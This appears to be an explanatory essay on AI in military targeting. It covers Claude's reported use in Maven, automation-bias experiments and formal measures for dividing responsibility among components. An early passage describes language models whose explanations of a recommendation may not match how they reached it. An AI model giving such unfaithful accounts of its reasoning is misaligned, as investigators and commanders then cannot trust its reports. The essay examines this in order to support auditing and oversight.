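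In the colonel's case, the warehouse ranked high because of night-time lorry traffic. Suppose a language model drafts the rationale for its nomination from the reports in the file. It might write that a human source and an intercepted call point to weapons storage. But the ranking model may never have used either report, in which case the warehouse would rank just as high if both were deleted. The rationale gives reasons to believe that the warehouse holds weapons, which the colonel may find useful, but an investigator would be wrong to treat them as the cause of the nomination.

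Even when the same language model makes a recommendation and explains it, the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the recommendation. The recommendation comes from calculations over billions of internal numbers, and the model has no dependable way to read those calculations back. When a user asks for the reason, the model generates more text that fits the conversation. Some models write out reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence because the answer can depend on it, but it may leave out something that affected the answer, such as how the officer phrased the question.

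Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to consider requiring suppliers to provide reasoning traces that are both readable and faithful, and to declare any limits on how far people can interpret their models. Staff can easily check whether a trace is readable by looking at it. To check whether it is faithful, they have to change something the trace cites, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. They need a saved copy of the question, the retrieved passages and the model version to do this, and a polished paragraph in the target file contains none of them.

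Human officers also justify decisions after the fact, and their memos can leave out the real reason. But an investigator can question an officer under oath and compare the answer with what colleagues remember, whereas questioning a model again just produces another rationale.

### Claude inside Maven

Palantir and Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, announced in November 2024 that they would bring it to classified networks. According to CSIS, Claude has powered the language-model functions of MSS. Accounts of what it did there differ, especially on targets:

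- The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
- Manson told Bateman that language models were not finding targets through computer vision but were speeding up the steps that allow a quick decision.
- Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Claude and Maven together to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. He names no source for this.
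- TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, describes Claude and other language models helping to identify potential military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

Some of the disagreement may be about words. Manson says that the American cell supporting Ukraine in 2022 described what it passed on with a term chosen to fall just short of the legal definition of a target. A "point of interest" and a "potential target" could be the same entry. Klare's account could also fit the others if Claude turned an officer's typed request into a database search and separate software did the ranking. On the evidence available, Claude probably influenced which places officers looked at, but nobody outside the classified system can establish how much. Anthropic may not know either. Manson doubts that the company could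 see everything the military did with its model, and according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, its chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike.

The Pentagon has since removed Claude. It had demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Staff kept using Claude during the bombing campaign, and the BBC's sources said they were still using it a month after the deadline. In October, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of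 Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

Two courts, applying different legal rules, reached different results on the supply chain risk label. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found it illegal. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's parallel designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. The rulings also bear on how a supplier can influence a decision. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed models, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. The appeals court stressed that the company builds restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Both points can be true, because any supplier's training choices affect later summaries even if it never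 touches the model again.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Clubic reports that he said the department now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. He may well be right that nothing stopped working, but Palantir has an interest in showing that it can swap models easily, and uninterrupted service is a weak test of operational impact. Two models given the same four reports on the warehouse could both answer promptly, but only one might mention the flour.

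### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Manson's claim that MSS could "process" about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS cites what is probably the same claim from her book, in which an unnamed NGA official credits language models with a fivefold increase in "targeting speed", on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

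Neither phrase makes clear what was counted. A system might "process" a target by drafting its description or by taking it through every step up to approval, and drafting 5,000 descriptions is far easier than taking 5,000 targets through every step.

The claimed count is clearly not a count of strikes. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, matching the rate claimed for MSS without language models, but averaged about 340 a day over the campaign. These strike figures neither confirm nor disprove the claim, and Manson cautions that the first day's total may not be due to AI.

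No public trial separates the language models' contribution from other changes in the same period. Palantir claims that the number of MSS users doubled every six months for more than two years. If the 5,000 is a total for all users, growth at that rate would produce a fivefold rise in about 14 months even if each user could do no more than before. The system also gained data feeds, and developers kept retraining its detectors.

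Sankar makes a much larger claim. Clubic reports him as saying that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts the work from 4,000 hours to four, a factor of 1,000, compared with the official's factor of five. The two men are presumably measuring different things. Four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds each, too little time for one person to examine every target, so some go unexamined unless someone else checks them.

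The same question applies to the 5,000 targets. If 100 reviewers each worked an eight-hour shift, they would have just under ten minutes per target. Ten reviewers would have less than one minute. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the system had flagged them.

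## How people respond to machine advice

The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" may have been deferring to the software, or he may have looked at each target and agreed. His click log would be the same either way. To measure how much machine advice changes people's judgements, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. Following a wrong output, such as a crane lorry labelled as a launcher, is an error of commission. Overlooking a real launcher because no alert appeared is an error of omission. People can also rely on machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to favour one's own judgement over a machine's advice, even when there is evidence that the machine does better.

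### Two measures of reliance

The switch rate is the share of initial judgements that people reverse after contrary advice:

switch rate = judgements reversed ÷ judgements the advice contradicted

If software disagrees with an analyst about 50 vehicles and she changes her mind about 20 of them, her switch rate is 40 per cent.

Weight of advice is for judgements on a scale:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

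Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, the software puts it at 80 per cent, and he revises his estimate to 60 per cent. He has moved 30 of the 50 points between his first estimate and the software's, so the weight he gave the advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it in full. If the advice matches his first estimate, the weight is undefined, although the agreement may well make him more confident.

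Neither measure shows whether the reliance was wise. Suppose an analyst sorting aircraft into friend and enemy is right 70 per cent of the time, and software whose errors are independent of hers is right 90 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the software is right in 79 per cent of cases, so she should always switch to its answer. If the software instead picks at random, it is right in 30 per cent of their disagreements, and she should never switch. A switch rate of 60 per cent would be too low in the first case and too high in the second.

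### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

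In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Because the advice was random, it contradicted about half of their answers, so the switch rate as defined above could be as high as 46 per cent.

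People who knew a little about AI switched their answers most often. The predicted switching rate after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it. These rates are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because they include switches to the right answer.

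Participants also did poorly on the task, averaging 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five. That is barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently from the public, but a later experiment suggests that they might.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They analysed errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

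The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The size of the rates depends on which rounds one counts:

| Rounds counted | Cadets who switched to a wrong answer | Public who switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Those in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Those in which the AI was wrong and the person had been right | about 11% | about 35% |

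The second row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The third row is a rough estimate, and the closest of the three to a switch rate. The estimate assumes that people were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, where the cadets scored 77 per cent and the public 52 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including education about AI, may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model gives this only limited support, because people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier.

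The experiment provides less evidence about distrust. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of rounds for the cadets and 45 per cent for the public, and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice. But these figures seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the participant's own answer. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which should give about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis covers 516. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept her answer therefore appears to count as having rejected correct advice, so real under-use was probably much lower.

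### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much higher switch rates in two studies, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

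The robot told participants that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. Participants also reversed about two-thirds of their decisions on whether to fire.

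Participants were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, so switching would have been reasonable if they had known the robot was a better judge. Their mistake was to assume this without evidence. In the online study they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although nobody had shown them how often it was right. Making the robot look and talk like a person had little effect. People reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications even when the adviser was a plain machine that showed its answer as text.

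The results may differ from West Point's partly because the cadets could check the aircraft's features against a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had disappeared. An analyst who can open the original image is more like the cadets, and a commander who sees only a merged record and a summary is more like Holbrook's participants. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate of how often officers would give way.

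### Three months with the same adviser

Most experiments last a few minutes, but in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months on simulated command tasks, such as validating targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21.

Each cadet then faced a fictional war dilemma with five options, running from 1 (sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians) to 5 (the reverse). Option 5 caused the fewest total deaths. The cadets chose an option, read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, and chose again. They then read the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, and made a final choice.

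After the first recommendation, 48 per cent of the cadets changed their choice, and the median moved from 2 to 3. If the steps between the options are treated as equal, a cadet who moved from 2 to 3 on advice to choose 5 gave that advice a weight of about one-third. The second recommendation brought the median back to 2, and about two-thirds of the cadets finished where they had started. The advice affected many of them, but its effect was easy to undo. Some might have changed their minds anyway, since no group answered the question again without advice.

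The robot and the human adviser had almost the same effect, at 49 and 48 per cent, though the groups were so small that a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction is possible. In their written explanations, cadets advised by the robot often questioned whether a machine could make moral judgements, yet as a group they shifted about as often as those with a human adviser. Asking staff whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how much it influences them.

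Attitude surveys are limited evidence of how people respond to machine advice. Kahn and colleagues cite studies by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, which found that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how forces should use and oversee it. Lushenko's 2025 study of the US military was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary. It is good evidence of what respondents say they would accept, but not of what they do when software contradicts them.

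### What changes how much people rely on advice

**Time pressure and workload.** Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites earlier evidence that automation bias grows under pressure and stress. This is plausible, since someone with 20 seconds for a file, as one officer reported for Lavender, can check little even if he distrusts the software. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. None of these experiments varied the number of tasks people had to do at once. The ICRC notes that armies already recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

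**Fatigue.** *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a test of software that points out possible underwater threats. The software did not improve detection when participants were alert. When participants using it were tired, their detection did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. This is a concern for night shifts, because a tired operator's confidence is a poor guide to which alerts need a second look.

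The best evidence on how experience affects people's response to machine advice comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The very experienced group did much better after wrong suggestions, but still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. Part of each gap comes from the benefit of right suggestions, so the figures do not show how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would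 have done alone.

**Reliability.** People check a machine less when it is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Staff can still act on fewer errors overall when the software is more accurate. Suppose one detector gives 20 wrong labels in every 100 and analysts catch 80 per cent of them, so four get through. A better detector gives two wrong labels, and the analysts, who have come to trust it, catch only one in ten, so on average fewer than two get through. The danger comes when snow or new terrain makes the better detector fail more often and the analysts go on checking as lightly as before.

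**Displayed confidence.** The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in this experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing from relying on it, even though preferring a tested system is sensible in general. The same habit would have misled them with the Air Force's targeting tool, which was badly overconfident. Because these experiments used only general descriptions of the adviser, they do not show how officers respond to a separate score for each target, such as 0.55 for one lorry and 0.95 for the next.

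Explanations may not help people catch errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users check the output work better. In one experiment on planning healthy meals, cited by Holbrook and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues reduced overtrust with features that make people think before they accept advice. A targeting system could ask an analyst for her own label before showing the software's, or show the software's only on request. Either would take extra time, and a result about meals may not carry over to targeting.

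### When people ignore good advice

Concern about military AI is mostly about people trusting it too much, but ignoring its advice can also do harm. If an analyst who is right 70 per cent of the time always goes with her own judgement instead of software that is right 90 per cent of the time, she makes 20 more mistakes in every 100 identifications. Some of those mistakes could involve civilians whom the software had recognised.

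People sometimes rate advice lower because a machine gave it. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* describes an experiment in which 57 master's students in computer science assessed recommendations taken from reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. They tended to disagree more with recommendations they believed came from AI. Expertise in machine learning made no difference, but students who knew more about security were more likely to agree with the recommendations. The students made these assessments on paper, with no attack to stop, so the results do not establish how security staff would behave in an emergency.

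Kahn and colleagues note that people generally judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An officer who ignores a correct warning may therefore be blamed less than one who acts on a false warning, particularly if nobody records dismissed warnings.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot

In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

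Some of the crew may have misread the Aegis system rather than distrusted it. The US military's investigation found that Aegis data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members were reporting that it was descending. The ship's large display screens did not show whether an aircraft was going up or down, and the official review recommended looking into adding this.

Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and its means of telling friend from enemy failed. Three people died in all. The units' established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings by default made matters worse.

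Telling crews to trust their machines less might have helped the Patriot crews in 2003, who needed training and procedures that made them question an automatic identification. It would have been useless or harmful aboard the *Vincennes* in 1988, where the crew needed a display that made the aircraft's climb obvious.

### From one adviser to a whole staff

Almost all these experiments test one person with one adviser and one decision at a time. Most participants were untrained volunteers, and the military ones were cadets. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they want similar tests with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. Until then, it is unknown whether a major with 15 years' experience would do better than a cadet, as the radiology results suggest, or would have grown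 used to accepting what the screen shows.

The aircraft and robot experiments also made people commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Users of the Maven Smart System usually see the yellow outline as soon as they look at the map. They may never form their own judgement, which would leave no initial answer from which to calculate a switch rate. If committing to an answer makes people more willing to defend it, the experiments understate how much such a display influences its users. The experiments also leave out errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure what people miss when no advice appears.

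In a real headquarters, people may defer to software because they have been told to. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that officers who repeatedly defer to software will also lose the practical judgement they need to question it. Both teach at the US Army's staff college, so they know how officers learn, but their essay offers no data, and a 12-minute experiment cannot test a claim about habits that build up over years.

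The largest gap concerns linked systems. Bode argues that people and machines share decisions across many places and networked systems, so studying one person with one machine misses much of what happens. A calculation shows how much it could miss. Suppose a test finds that an officer gives any single piece of machine advice a weight of 0.3. She first puts the chance that a building is a weapons store at 30 per cent. A map marker gives 80 per cent, and she moves to 45 per cent. A ranked list and then a written summary give the same 80 per cent figure, moving her to 55.5 per cent and then to about 63 per cent.

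Over the evening she has given the machines a weight of 0.66, more than twice what the test found, although she was equally cautious each time. If the marker, the list and the summary all came from one image, she has counted the same evidence three times, as badly designed fusion software would.

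## Why influence cannot simply be divided among the parts

The officer who saw a map marker, then a ranked list and then a written summary raised her estimate by 15 points after the marker but only about 7 after the summary. The difference came from the order in which she saw them, not from the marker being more persuasive, because all three gave the same figure and she gave each the same weight. If she had read the summary first, it would have raised her estimate by 15 points.

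Overlap of this kind causes trouble even in a case with no people and no probabilities. Imagine a headquarters that approves a site for attack by a fixed rule:

approved = database AND (detector OR ranking model)

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters approves a site if the database lists it as military and either an image detector or a ranking model flags it. All three systems give a positive result for a depot, so the headquarters approves it. No real approval is this mechanical, but even with the rule, the inputs and the outcome all known, three respectable measures of influence give three different results.

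### Three measures of one approval

The but-for test checks whether the outcome would have occurred without a particular action. If the database had not listed the depot, the headquarters would not have approved it, so the database scores 1. If the detector had not flagged it, the ranking model's flag would have been enough, so the detector scores 0. The ranking model scores 0 for the same reason.

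Both zeros are correct, but together they are misleading, because there would have been no approval if both flags had been missing. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains that the test can also be applied to a set of actions. The two flags pass it as a pair. If different companies supplied the detector and the ranking model, each could truthfully claim that its product had made no difference.

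The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is a way of sharing a joint gain among players. Start with all three components absent, add them one at a time, and credit the one whose arrival produces the approval. Then average over every possible order. Here there are six:

- In the two orders that begin with the database, the next component to arrive gets the credit. That is the detector once and the ranking model once.
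- In the other four, at least one flag is already there when the database arrives, so the database gets the credit.

The database therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and the detector and the ranking model get 1/6 each.

Chockler and Halpern proposed the degree of responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame*. A factor's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change to make it decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote passes the but-for test. But if five voters had switched sides, each remaining vote would have been decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. For the depot, the database is already decisive, so it scores 1. The detector would become decisive after one change, removing the ranking model's flag, so it scores 1/2. The ranking model also scores 1/2.

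| Measure | Database | Detector | Ranking model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, all absent at the start | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

These measures serve different purposes. The but-for test shows what would have happened if one component alone had failed. The Shapley value divides the credit for an outcome into shares that add up to the whole, which is useful for splitting a bill. The degree of responsibility describes how close each component came to being decisive, and its values need not add up to a fixed total. If a rule required all ten components to be positive, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 but a Shapley value of 1/10.

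Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they call "responsibility", which is separate from the duty to answer for a strike. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a version of their measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. That finding is evidence about how people judge, and it doesn't show that the measure is the right one for an investigation.

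Even with one measure, the score depends on how much detail the causal model includes. Suppose the software approves a listed site as soon as one flag arrives, and the detector's flag arrives one second before the ranking model's. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock gets there first. By their reasoning, the ranking model's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0, because its flag arrived after the site was approved. The detector's degree rises to 1, but it stays at 1/2 if the analyst rules out as unreasonable the scenario in which the detector sends no flag and the ranking model's flag still has no effect.

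Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility someone should have expected before acting. In a firing squad of ten where one unknown rifle is loaded, the person holding it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose the engineer who switched on the detector knew that the database listed half of all sites and that the ranking model independently flagged a fifth of them. For a site the detector flagged, the expected degree of responsibility is 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2), or 0.45. This figure does not depend on what the ranking model later did at the depot.

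*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes another way to share out the credit, called average participation. It would give the database 2/7 and each of the others 1/14, leaving more than half of the total unassigned. The Shapley value always assigns the whole total, but it fails a condition intended to stop agents from reducing their blame by performing worse. Average participation meets a weak form of that condition, so choosing between the two methods means giving up one of these properties.

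### The comparison behind a Shapley value

The Shapley calculation began with all three components absent, and treated "absent" as if it meant "negative". That starting point is called the baseline. Staff might reasonably prefer a different one:

- If they only ever consider sites that the database lists as military, the natural comparison is with a listed site that has no flags.
- If the ranking model produces the list they work from, every site they see has its flag, so the natural comparison is with a site that has that flag and nothing else.
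- They could also compare the depot with an average site. Suppose that the database lists half of all sites and that each flag appears on 10 per cent of them, all independently.

| Baseline | Database | Detector | Ranking model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three negative | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Listed, with no flags | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Flagged by the ranking model only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
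| Average site | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.91 |

The total in the last row is below 1 because the headquarters would approve 9.5 per cent of average sites anyway, so only the remaining 90.5 percentage points can be divided among the parts.

Depending on the baseline, the database's share ranges from nothing to everything, although nothing about the depot has changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this is not a failure of the method, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. That is right, but it places responsibility on whoever chooses the baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference point, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the criteria for choosing a baseline can be unclear. A supplier could pick the baseline that made its own component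 look least important without making an arithmetic error.

When components are correlated, the analyst must also choose how to fill in the outputs of absent components. Suppose the headquarters changes its rule so that approval depends only on the database and the detector. The ranking model still runs, and it always agrees with the detector. One version of the Shapley value fills in missing outputs while ignoring those that are present. With the average site as the baseline, it gives the ranking model 0. Another version estimates the missing outputs from those present, so a flag from the ranking model counts as evidence of a flag from the detector. This version gives the ranking model 0.30, the same as the detector, even though the rule never uses the ranking model's output.

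Users of the Shapley value often cite a proof that it is the only method with certain attractive properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this proof loses its meaning because the value can be applied in many ways that give very different results. They also found versions that give credit to inputs a model never uses. An investigator might still want the version that infers missing outputs, for example to learn which signals would have helped an outsider predict the approval, though a signal can predict the approval well without having influenced it.

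### When one component acts through another

In the original case, the detector and the ranking model worked separately, but in practice a ranking model may well take detections as an input. Suppose it flagged the depot only because the detector had. If the detector had not flagged the depot, the ranking model would not have either, and the headquarters would not have approved it. The detector's but-for score is now 1 instead of 0, although the approval rule and all three outputs are the same as before.

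When one thing affects another through something in between, researchers call this mediation. The detector has a direct effect on the approval and an indirect effect through the ranking model. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains that one can measure a direct effect by holding the intermediate step constant, but cannot isolate an indirect effect that way. The usual solution is to imagine giving different inputs to the two paths. In the notation of *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome if the first component outputs a while the intermediate one behaves as if that output had been a′. With 1 for a flag from the detector and 0 for silence, the depot has four possibilities:

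- Y(1, M(1)) = 1. This is what happened.
- Y(0, M(0)) = 0. The detector is silent and the ranking model follows it.
- Y(1, M(0)) = 1. The detector flags the depot, but the ranking model behaves as if it had not.
- Y(0, M(1)) = 1. The detector is silent, but the ranking model behaves as if it had flagged the depot.

The detector's total effect is the difference between the first two outcomes, which is 1. One way to divide it is to start with both paths off and turn them on one at a time. Whichever path is turned on first, direct or indirect, produces the approval, and the other adds nothing. Overlap therefore prevents a clean division between two paths from a single component, just as it did between two components.

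Longer chains have more paths. A detection may reach an officer as a marker on the map, through the ranking, and in a written summary that also mentions the ranking. A path-specific effect is how the decision would change if only one of these paths carried a different input. To measure the effect through the summary alone, engineers could remove the detection from the language model's input and leave the map and the ranking unchanged.

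Path-specific effects are much harder to work out from logs. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models* (2026) deals with an easy case, in which every effect is a constant and the effects along a path can be multiplied. If a detection adds ten points to a site's ranking score and each point adds two percentage points to the chance of approval, this path contributes 20 percentage points. The rule for the depot has no such constants, because a flag from the ranking model decides the outcome if the detector has not already flagged the site and has no effect otherwise.

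Logs can also be misleading when they omit something that affects several steps. Heavy lorry traffic might raise a site's rank and separately make an officer suspicious of it. If the logs omit the traffic, the ranking will look more influential than it was. Researchers often assume there are no such hidden common causes, but *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) states that even a standard assumption of this type, sequential ignorability, is not enough to identify path-specific direct and indirect effects.

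Some effects also pass through the people who act later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the part of an action's effect that spreads through later agents' actions from the part that works through the state of the world. For example, if a captain sends a drone over a valley, her colonel may approve a strike after seeing the images, and a launcher crew may leave after hearing the drone. Only the first of these effects depends on the colonel.

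### Later decisions that respond to earlier ones

People adapt to what others have done, which complicates any test that changes one action and holds the rest fixed. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a bodyguard who puts an antidote in his client's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison, and the client survives. A widely used definition of causation counts the antidote as a cause of his survival because he would have died if the coffee had contained poison and no antidote, even though the assassin would not have added poison without the antidote.

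Something similar could happen in a headquarters where an analyst forwards doubtful files only when an experienced lawyer is on duty, because she trusts him to catch mistakes. If he rejects one, he appears to have prevented a strike, but she would not have forwarded the file if he had been away. To avoid such mistaken conclusions, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition of causation that takes account of what each agent knew when choosing an action.

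They tested several definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. Correcting for the problems they had identified changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method. A card game is poor evidence of how large the change would be in a headquarters, but it shows that definitions can matter a great deal when every move is on record.

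The amount of calculation is another obstacle, because twenty components can be present or absent in more than a million combinations. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to find causes. This may save a lot of computing time, but analysts must still choose a definition.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also point out that when behaviour is partly random, several causal models can fit it equally well and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a large, perfect trial finds that officers approve 80 per cent of a certain type of file when it is flagged and 40 per cent when it is not. If an officer has just approved a flagged file, these rates do not establish whether she would have approved it without the flag.

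The trial cannot show what share of the approvals depended on the flag. If a flag never leads officers to reject a file they would otherwise approve, the 40 per cent of files they would approve without one are all among the 80 per cent they approve with one. The flag then made the difference in half of the approvals. But if some officers distrust the software and reject certain files because of the flag, it could have made the difference in as many as 75 per cent of the approvals. Both accounts fit the trial's results, because nobody can observe the same officer judging the same file for the first time both with and without the flag.

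### The officer's share of the uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, look at many decisions together instead of one. They measure the human share as the uncertainty left in the decision once the machine's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the final decision and Y is the machine's output. H is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible results, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The human share is 0 if the machine's output predicts every decision perfectly, and 1 if it doesn't help predict them at all.

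Say the machine recommends approval for half of all sites and rejection for the other half, and the officer follows 95 per cent of its recommendations of each kind. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, because her decisions also divide evenly. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.29 bits, so her share is about 0.29. It would be about 0.08 if she followed 99 per cent of the recommendations, and 0.81 if she followed 75 per cent.

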